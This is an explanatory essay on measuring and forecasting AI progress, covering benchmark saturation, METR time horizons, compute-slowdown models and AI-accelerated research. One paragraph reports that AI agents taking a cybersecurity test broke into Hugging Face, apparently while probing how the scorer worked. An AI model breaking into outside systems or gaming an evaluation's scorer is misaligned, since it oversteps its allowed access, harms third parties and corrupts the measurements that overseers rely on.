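No score can rise above 100%, so every successful test eventually stops registering progress. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's capability rises by the same amount each year and its score on a test follows an S-shaped curve:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The score rises by 10 points, then 38, then 38 again, then 10. Progress would appear to speed up if we looked only at the first three years and to slow down if we looked only at the last three, but the underlying pace never changed.

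Researchers usually replace a test once models score near the maximum on it. Scores on the new test are not comparable with scores on the old one, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out, so researchers cannot combine them into a long-term trend.

Faulty questions can make scores flatten well below 100%. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the test of software problems. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had checks that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, so a model that solved every problem correctly could still lose up to 16 percentage points.

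The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Leaked answers and cheating both raise scores without any gain in ability. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded the following month that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. Leaks and cheating usually make progress look too fast, so a cleaner test can give the false impression that progress has slowed.

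### What the main series show

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | about 8 points a year before April 2024 | 14 to 15 points a year since |
| METR's time horizon at 50% success | 4 minutes (GPT-4, March 2023) | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |

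The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best guide to general progress because it combines many tests. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

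The index cannot reliably detect a change of pace over a few months. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 (90% range: 140.9 to 143.7), and o3 scored 147.1 four months later (90% range: 145.3 to 148.5). The true gain could therefore be much smaller or larger than 4.4 points. Epoch AI warns that scores for models from before 2023 are very uncertain.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes how METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a range of software and research tasks, and it has AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve to how success falls as tasks take people longer, then uses the curve to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 50% or 80% of the time. The paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven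 months since 2019, with signs of faster growth since 2024.

This method needs tasks that the model mostly fails, and METR began to run out of them in 2026. Timothy Lee reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours and said measurements above that were unreliable with its existing tasks.

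The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. This raised the implied growth rate from about 10x a year to about 17x, for mostly the same models.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months (10x a year). If these second-hand figures are right, time horizons have kept growing well past the old 16-hour limit.

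Scores on the other two tests rose from near zero much faster, but that is weak evidence about the pace of progress, because a steady rise in capability can produce a rapid rise in scores over part of a test's range. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle-like environments that people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics test. Its two scores in the table come from different versions, because Epoch AI found many errors and corrected the test in June 2026.

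### Evidence of acceleration

The strongest claim that progress is speeding up comes from METR's review of internal data at Anthropic. On Anthropic's own index, capability has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called that figure very uncertain.

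Outsiders cannot check most of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The conclusion also relies on unreleased models. thezvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump, Claude Mythos Preview, with no other change in pace.

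The writer Ramez Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that some of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with rivals. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. The evidence that progress has accelerated since late 2025 is therefore weaker than the evidence that it has not slowed.

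### The same models in different units

Whether returns seem to be diminishing depends heavily on the unit. Globaia explains that the index's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Naam's rule of thumb is that about five index points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon at 80% success among the models METR tested.

At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times, or grow about 7x. Suppose training compute grows 5x a year, as in the largest known runs, and a model starts with a score of 150 and a horizon of one hour:

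| Year | Compute | Index | Time horizon | Index points gained per added unit of compute | Hours gained per added unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 150 | 1 hour | – | – |
| 1 | 5 | 164 | 7 hours | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 25 | 178 | 49 hours | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 125 | 192 | 343 hours | 0.14 | 2.9 |

For the same models, the index points gained per unit of compute fall each year to a fifth of the previous year's figure, while the hours gained per unit of compute rise.

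Returns rise in this way only if the time horizon grows faster than compute, not just exponentially. At METR's older rate of doubling every seven months, or 3.3x a year, the gain would fall from about 0.57 hours per unit of compute in the first year to 0.37 in the second.

The table exaggerates the return on training compute by crediting it with all progress. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the year's gains had come largely without larger training runs. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to 25% that year.

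Ordinary test scores have the same problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%. That is a gain of 7 percentage points, or 20% fewer failures. Astra also took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol, a difference the score does not measure.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, despite coming out nearly three years apart. Loss then fell substantially between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. The leading models gained more than 13 index points between September 2024 and August 2025, mostly from later training and reasoning, so someone who looked only at loss would wrongly conclude that progress had stopped until late 2025.

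The flat period in OpenAI's data may be partly a measurement error. After GPT-4, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which can alter the loss, and it tested the models on only a small amount of text. Toby Ord suspects this explains the shape of the chart, though thezvi doubts it.

A time horizon in hours is usually closer to what a business pays for than index points are. But a model that can handle a two-week task is not necessarily twice as valuable as one that can handle only a one-week task, so growth in the time horizon doesn't measure economic value either.

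### How small gains in accuracy produce long tasks

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues explain why progress can look slow on short tests but fast on long tasks. If each step of a task succeeds with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the whole task, the chance of completing *n* steps is *pⁿ*. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives the number of steps that the model completes half the time:

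**n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)**

| Success at each step | Steps completed with 50% success | Steps completed with 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.5% would add only half a point to its score on a test of single steps. But it would halve the error rate, which doubles the length of task the model can complete without error 50% of the time, from 69 steps to 138. A developer can therefore get large practical gains from improvements that barely change the score on a short test.

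The formula assumes that every step is equally difficult and that the model never recovers from a mistake. A model that notices and corrects its errors can complete longer tasks than the formula predicts. If one error makes the next more likely, the tasks a model can complete will be shorter than predicted.

The formula seems too simple to fit METR's data. Under the formula, the task length at 50% success is always about 3.1 times the length at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR measured 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, so the ratio was about 11. One likely reason is that models cannot do some kinds of task, however short, and fixing occasional slips would not help with those.

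Sinha and colleagues' argument also does not establish how much compute it takes to halve the error rate. If errors fell only as fast as the reducible loss in pretraining, each doubling of task length would take 49 to 90 times as much compute, or more than two years if compute grew 5x a year. Time horizons have doubled about every four months, so other improvements, such as reinforcement learning, must have reduced errors much faster. The formula gives no reason to expect this to continue.

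### Reliability on METR's tasks

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects that METR's best-known chart measures the task length at which models fail half the time, a failure rate most employers would not accept. He notes that the 80% chart has the same general shape but much lower values, and that there are no figures for 95% or 99%. Under the simple formula above, a 16-hour horizon at 50% success would shrink to about 14 minutes at 99%. If the real ratio between the horizons is larger, as it was for Opus 4.5, the 99% horizon would be even shorter.

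A model's time horizon at 80% success can be shorter than its horizon at 50% without growing more slowly. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% but was no better than older models at 80%. By early 2026, the 80% horizon had reached about four hours with Claude Mythos Preview, according to Naam.

### Gains on OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers rare data on real work. It estimates how often coding agents completed research tasks on their own, grouped by how long a person would have needed. These figures allow a rough estimate of the task length at different success rates:

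| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Task length at 50% success (rough extrapolation) | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Task length at 80% success (rough extrapolation) | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The extrapolation uses the odds of success, or successes per failure. In March, doubling a task's length halved the odds, from 0.30 to 0.15. In October, it cut them by 37%, from 0.85 to 0.54. If each month's pattern holds for shorter tasks, the task length at 50% success grew about 2.6x in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the length at 80% success grew only 1.3x.

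In September, Naam took OpenAI's earlier data, which ended in July, to show flat performance. The new figures show clear gains on tasks of two hours or more, but they support his November argument that reliability is improving much more slowly than forecasts implied. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI estimate adjusts for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Index scores would imply tasks 33 times longer at OpenAI and 41 times longer at Google.

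Part of this gap comes from how METR times its tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task with two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. Naam writes that an expert might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for that would still leave a gap of 3x to 4x. Agents at both companies were doing work that the experts around them knew well.

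Agents can also fail for reasons unrelated to a task's length. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs but only 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. If an agent fails a fifth of its tasks regardless of length, its 80% horizon stays near zero, no matter how much its 50% horizon rises. Better instructions and tools could then improve reliability more than a more capable model would.

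OpenAI's figures come from tasks that researchers gave to agents, not from a fixed test. The company warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The figures understate progress if researchers assigned harder work as the agents improved, and overstate it if they learned to choose tasks that suited the agents.

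### Work that tests leave out

Most tests cover work that a computer can mark. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists other differences between METR's original tasks and real jobs. The tasks involved no cooperation or competition with others, rarely required careful use of a limited resource, and seldom punished mistakes.

Developers also use reinforcement learning mainly on work with checkable answers, so training favours the kinds of task that dominate benchmarks. Benchmark gains may therefore overstate progress on other work. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found that models struggled to learn from experience in a complex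 board game.

METR has also compared AI agents with people by how much they achieve for the same money. Its expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is cheaper. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a training method that volunteers had already heavily optimised. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%. Models are therefore improving on this measure too, although people still achieved more for the money at larger budgets.

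OpenAI's researchers find their agents useful despite these weaknesses. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the best coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median was 40% of the team's staff. These choices were hypothetical, and the respondents work for the company that makes the agents. Actual use has also grown quickly, and in October the median researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September.

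## What a compute slowdown would do to AI progress

If growth in compute halves, growth in AI capability may halve too, because developers need compute both to train models and to run the experiments that lead to better training methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, November 2025) derives this result using the time horizon as its measure of capability and assuming that research depends mainly on compute. That assumption becomes weaker if AI systems do much of the research themselves, and there is some evidence that they have begun to.

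### From compute to time horizons

The model has four main quantities:

- *Y* is the time horizon at 50% success.
- *C* is the compute spent on training runs.
- *E* is the compute spent on research experiments.
- *A* is algorithmic efficiency, so *A* × *C* is effective compute.

Growth in this model means doublings per year, so 4x a year counts as 2 and 2x a year counts as 1. The result follows in four steps:

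1. The time horizon depends on effective compute. If each doubling of effective compute adds γ doublings to the horizon, growth in *Y* equals γ × (growth in *A* + growth in *C*).
2. Algorithms improve through experiments. A standard formula from the economics of innovation gives the rate of improvement: d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ. Here λ sets how much a larger experimental budget helps, and β sets how much harder each further percentage gain becomes as methods improve.
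3. If *E* stopped growing, efficiency would still rise, but by a smaller percentage each year. If *E* grows at a steady rate, growth in *A* settles within months at about λ/β times that rate.
4. If developers keep the same split between training and experiments, *C* and *E* both grow as fast as total research compute, *R*.

Putting these together gives:

**growth in Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in R**

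Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, doubling research compute doubles training compute and eventually makes algorithms 1.93x more efficient. Effective compute rises 3.9x, which multiplies the time horizon by about 1.85. If compute grows 4x a year, the horizon doubles about every seven months, the pace METR measured from 2019 to 2025.

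### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first step on Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Models within each family have nearly the same training methods but different amounts of compute, so *A* stays fixed while *C* varies. If γ is constant, plotting log horizon against log compute should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope.

The test had 30 data points. The researchers estimated horizons for Qwen from benchmark scores and measured those for Llama directly on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. After they adjusted for differences in level between model families and between benchmarks, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

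The lines flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained its 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter models on the same text, so the largest had relatively little text for its size. To adjust for this, the researchers replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss. This raised the R² to 0.949, but some flattening remained.

The models cover about four orders of magnitude of compute, but they come from only two families, and the largest was trained with less than a tenth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive.

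They also did not test the second and third steps, which account for about half of a slowdown's effect. If algorithms improved at the same pace regardless of how much compute developers had, halving compute growth would reduce growth in the horizon by only about a quarter.

### The forecast from OpenAI's 2025 plan

For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues did not need separate values for γ and λ/β. They took the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth at OpenAI from 2018 to 2025, which was close to 1, and multiplied it by expected compute growth:

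**future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth**

The researchers based their expected compute growth up to 2030 on OpenAI's spending projections, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. The researchers assumed that growth would continue at the 2029–2030 rate after that.

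On this path, models can complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. They reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than the simple trend suggests. This delay is longer because models reach any given task length later at 80% reliability than at 50%, so more of the progress has to happen after compute growth slows. Delays are also longer for longer tasks, for the same reason.

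### An example with different growth rates

Suppose that compute grows 4x a year and the time horizon doubles every four months, about as fast as recent measurements suggest. The horizon then doubles three times a year while compute doubles twice, a ratio of 1.5. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings:

| Growth in compute per year | Doubling time of the horizon | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
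|---|---|---|
| 4x | 4 months | 14 months |
| 2.5x | 6 months | 20 months |
| 2x | 8 months | 27 months |
| 1.4x | 16 months | 56 months |

Growth of 2.5x matches the recent growth in chip sales, and 2x is close to the growth planned for the largest sites in 2028. Growth of 1.4x is about the lowest that the capex forecasts for 2028 imply for new capacity.

A later slowdown has little effect on goals that are already close, but it can still delay distant ones by years. Suppose compute keeps growing 4x for another year and only then slows:

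| Goal, starting from 16 hours | No slowdown | 2x after one year | 1.4x after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 14 months | 15 months | 18 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 28 months | 44 months | 77 months |

These times assume a ratio of 1.5. With the published values of γ and λ/β, the ratio is only about 0.9, and going from 16 to 167 hours would take about 23 months at 4x, 46 months at 2x and 95 months at 1.4x.

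Both tables also leave out the time it takes to turn new compute into a finished model. Because of that delay, capability would probably keep growing at its old pace for some months after compute growth slowed.

### What has changed since the forecast

Developers and hyperscalers have raised their spending since OpenAI's 2025 plan, so the slowdown may come later or be milder than the plan implied.

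The forecast's starting point is also out of date. The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra can already complete tasks that take people about a working week. If so, one-month tasks are only about two doublings away, or about eight months at the four-month pace. Even if compute grew only 1.4x a year, the example's ratio would put one-month tasks in 2029, so 2033 now looks too late unless progress slows far more than the model implies.

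Recent progress also casts doubt on the central assumption of a constant ratio. Time horizons used to double about every seven months and now double about every four, but compute growth does not appear to have sped up in the same proportion. Reinforcement learning may have made each unit of compute more productive, which could raise γ, or AI may have begun to speed up research, which would add an input that the model leaves out.

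Returns could also get worse as compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues repeated their analysis with a formula that lets γ fall with scale, which fitted the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. Under this formula, a compute slowdown delayed one-week tasks by seven years, compared with two in the main forecast. The main forecast gives the minimum delay if returns fall with scale and the maximum if they rise.

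Developers could soften a slowdown by shifting compute from experiments to training, but this helps only once. If final training runs went from 10% to 20% of research compute, training compute would double and experimental compute would fall by about 11%. With the published values, this would make the horizon about 30% longer, equal to only a month and a half of progress at the four-month pace.

A slowdown could also reinforce itself, because developers pay for compute partly with revenue from better models. Slower progress could reduce revenue growth, and so the money available for compute. Whitfill and colleagues treat future compute as given, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, includes this feedback.

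### Whether researchers can make up for scarce compute

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model, giving labour about two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research and compute one-third. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6x a year. If its staff keeps growing at that rate, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

Hiring makes little difference because staff numbers grow slowly, but the amount of work AI agents do could grow much faster. In this version of the model, if compute growth fell from 4x to 2x a year, the combined research labour of people and AI would have to grow about 6.7x a year to keep the horizon on its old path.

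This calculation assumes that extra labour can partly replace missing compute. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, so extra labour is useless without extra compute. The higher σ is, the more easily labour can take the place of compute. With equal weights on labour *L* and experimental compute *E*, the usual formula is:

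**research output = (½Lᵖ + ½Eᵖ)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1) / σ**

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, estimates that an automated researcher could do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human. It would work about ten times as fast and never stop. If a company replaced each researcher with one such system but had no more compute for experiments, the effect would depend almost entirely on σ:

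| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research output with 10x labour | Research output with 50x labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 7.1x |
| 2 | 4.3x | 16x |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, from data on AI companies. In their main model, labour and compute were strong substitutes, but in a second model, which allowed for the rising cost of experiments at frontier scale, σ was close to zero.

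The second result makes sense if some ideas can be tested only on very large models. If a company's compute grows fourfold but the compute needed for a frontier-scale experiment also grows fourfold, the company can run no more of these experiments than before, however many researchers it has. Whitfill and Wu warn that their data on research compute and wages are limited, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

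*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical paper on automated research, separates two ways better AI can help. Efficiency lets developers get more AI research from the same compute, while capability reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. The paper explicitly leaves out limits from training and experimental compute, so its results cannot settle whether better AI could make up for a compute slowdown.

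AI researchers also need compute for their own work. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

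Agents would therefore compete with experiments, training and customers for scarce chips. Falling inference costs would ease this competition. If the cost of a given task falls 5x to 10x a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the same chips can do far more research work each year, but they can't run many more frontier-scale experiments.

### When AI research speeds itself up

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. AI can speed up research without making acceleration self-sustaining. Even fully automated research might not be enough if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

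Whether progress reaches this point depends on the strength of a loop with three links:

1. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient. Research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both grown about 3x a year, so the paper assumes that 1% more effort eventually brings about 1% more efficiency.
2. More efficient algorithms make models more capable. Each 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
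3. More capable models add to research effort. If each index point adds *x*%, a gain of 0.065 points adds 0.065*x*%.

The loop sustains itself if an initial gain of 1% comes back as more than 1%:

**1 × 0.065 × x > 1, so x must exceed about 15**

Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7. Under this model, the loop would have sustained itself only if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had raised Anthropic's research effort by 15%.

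The paper estimates that the actual gain was at most about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A gain of 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, is about fourfold.

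The fourfold estimate is probably too high. It came from an internal survey of 130 employees, and Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's developers also produced eight times as much code as before, but the company says this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Even if each person became four times as productive, total research effort would rise less than fourfold, because research also depends on compute.

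The 15% threshold is uncertain as well, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. The table applies the paper's formula to other estimates of algorithmic progress, with research inputs still growing 3x a year:

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 3x a year | 15% |
| 6x a year | 9% |
| 10x a year | 7% |

An article in Epoch AI's newsletter gave growth of 10x as its best guess. At that rate, a 9% gain per point would already be enough, but this combines a high estimate of algorithmic progress with a high estimate of productivity. The threshold would rise if research inputs are now growing faster than 3x, as they might be given the surge in OpenAI's use of coding agents.

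In a July research note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* estimates that the loop would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures of 9% and 15% imply only about 1.7 times. Differing estimates of how much AI helps could explain much of the gap. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated gains of 1.4x to 2x. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains come to 2% to 4% per point, so the loop would need to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range.

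Naam is sceptical partly because AI does so little research alone. In the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without help 86% of research tasks of under 15 minutes. On Anthropic's chart of its own research, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of tasks but completed none fully autonomously. To run a research loop without people, AI would have to complete many tasks in sequence, reliably, over weeks or months.

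Patel thinks this could change quickly. He compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from unreliable arithmetic to solving major open problems in about three years. In both fields, a computer can check many results, and persistent searching finds easy gains that people missed. The comparison is weaker for ideas that developers can test only in expensive training runs.

### Why an acceleration might stop

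Even if the loop became strong enough, it might not stay that way. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt" in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part limits further gains. Suppose two steps each take half of a training run's compute. If AI makes one of them ten times more efficient, the run takes 55% as much compute as before, a gain of 1.8x. Even if that step needed no compute, the gain could not exceed 2x until someone improved the other step.

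Some improvements also have a limit. Software that uses a chip at 50% of its potential can become at most twice as efficient. AI may help most with such well-defined problems, since a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster. Testing a new model design, by contrast, may require a large and expensive training run.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick low-hanging apples. An agent can make the easy improvements right away, but it progresses slowly when only the hard ones are left.

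METR's test on training a small language model is consistent with this, because even the best agents gained little. According to The Decoder, volunteers had already made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each further 1% gain. But the problem was unusually well optimised, and agents may find more easy gains in newer areas such as reinforcement learning.

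The time between generations of models also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth towards infinity in finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes is a central factor.

Suppose each generation of AI makes research 1.5 times faster than the last. If every generation takes six months, research speed grows at a steady 2.25x a year. If faster research instead shortens each generation proportionally, the generations take 6 months, then 4, then 2.7 and so on, and infinitely many would fit into 18 months. Fixed delays such as construction and long training runs prevent this, and a shortage of compute could lengthen those delays.

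### What the laboratories have measured

The most direct evidence of AI speeding up research comes from METR's eleven-week review of Anthropic. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true speedup could be between 1.3x and 3x, according to Infobae.

In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested a rival explanation, that Claude Mythos Preview might owe its strong results to an unusually large rise in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain. METR is confident that faster compute growth was not the cause, which counts against this explanation. If METR is right, the pace of progress can change without a matching change in training compute, which the simple proportional rule doesn't allow for. Anthropic may, however, have given its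 researchers more compute for experiments.

METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration is much less certain, but it gives a rough idea of how much AI helps. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would have been 1.2. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI.

Employees reported far larger gains. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's speed-up does not translate directly into faster progress for the company.

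If the doubling were real and applied to all research effort, it would meet the 15% threshold as long as the newer model scored less than about five index points higher. It is not known whether the doubling is real or whether it applies to all research effort, and compute still limits what faster researchers can achieve.

Estimates of Anthropic's acceleration of AI development have risen as newer models were added to the data. TheZvi lists estimates of at least 1.5x when Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September, then about 1.7x for Haiku 5.5 and 1.9x in METR's report. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

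METR's figure may be too high. Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Anthropic's researchers also still use AI mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended withholding much of the evidence, saying it was commercially sensitive and could help other companies move faster.

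METR saw no major obstacle from algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this, because its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the review. The review also took place while Anthropic's compute was growing quickly, so it provides no direct evidence of how AI-assisted research would fare in a compute shortage.

If progress stayed proportional to compute growth and AI remained just as helpful, halving compute growth would slow a developer from twice its earlier pace back to that earlier pace. With METR's speedup range of 1.3x to 3x, the result would be 0.65 to 1.5 times the earlier pace. Progress would be slower if a chip shortage also left less compute for the AI systems that help with research, and faster if those systems kept getting better at finding ways to do without more compute.

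## The competing forecasts and what each assumes

Recent forecasts of AI progress range from fully automated programming around 2028 to human-level AI around 2050. The forecasters assume different things about compute, data and AI-assisted research. But they also predict different milestones under different conditions, so some of them disagree less than their dates suggest.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), commissioned by Google DeepMind, extends existing trends to 2030. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, uses a mathematical model of AI research that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sets out four scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute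 surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Its spring 2026 results appear in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The table also includes Toby Ord and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| Forecast | Money and hardware | Data | Algorithms | AI speeding up its own research | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
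| Epoch AI, September 2025 | Training compute grows 4–5x a year until 2030 | Synthetic data, images and video make up for scarce text | Improve along with compute | Left out of the main forecast | Training runs 1,000 times larger by 2030, no date for general intelligence |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Compute growth slows over time | Improves in step with algorithms | Account for most progress, but get harder to improve | Central to the forecast | Automated coding around 2028 to 2030 |
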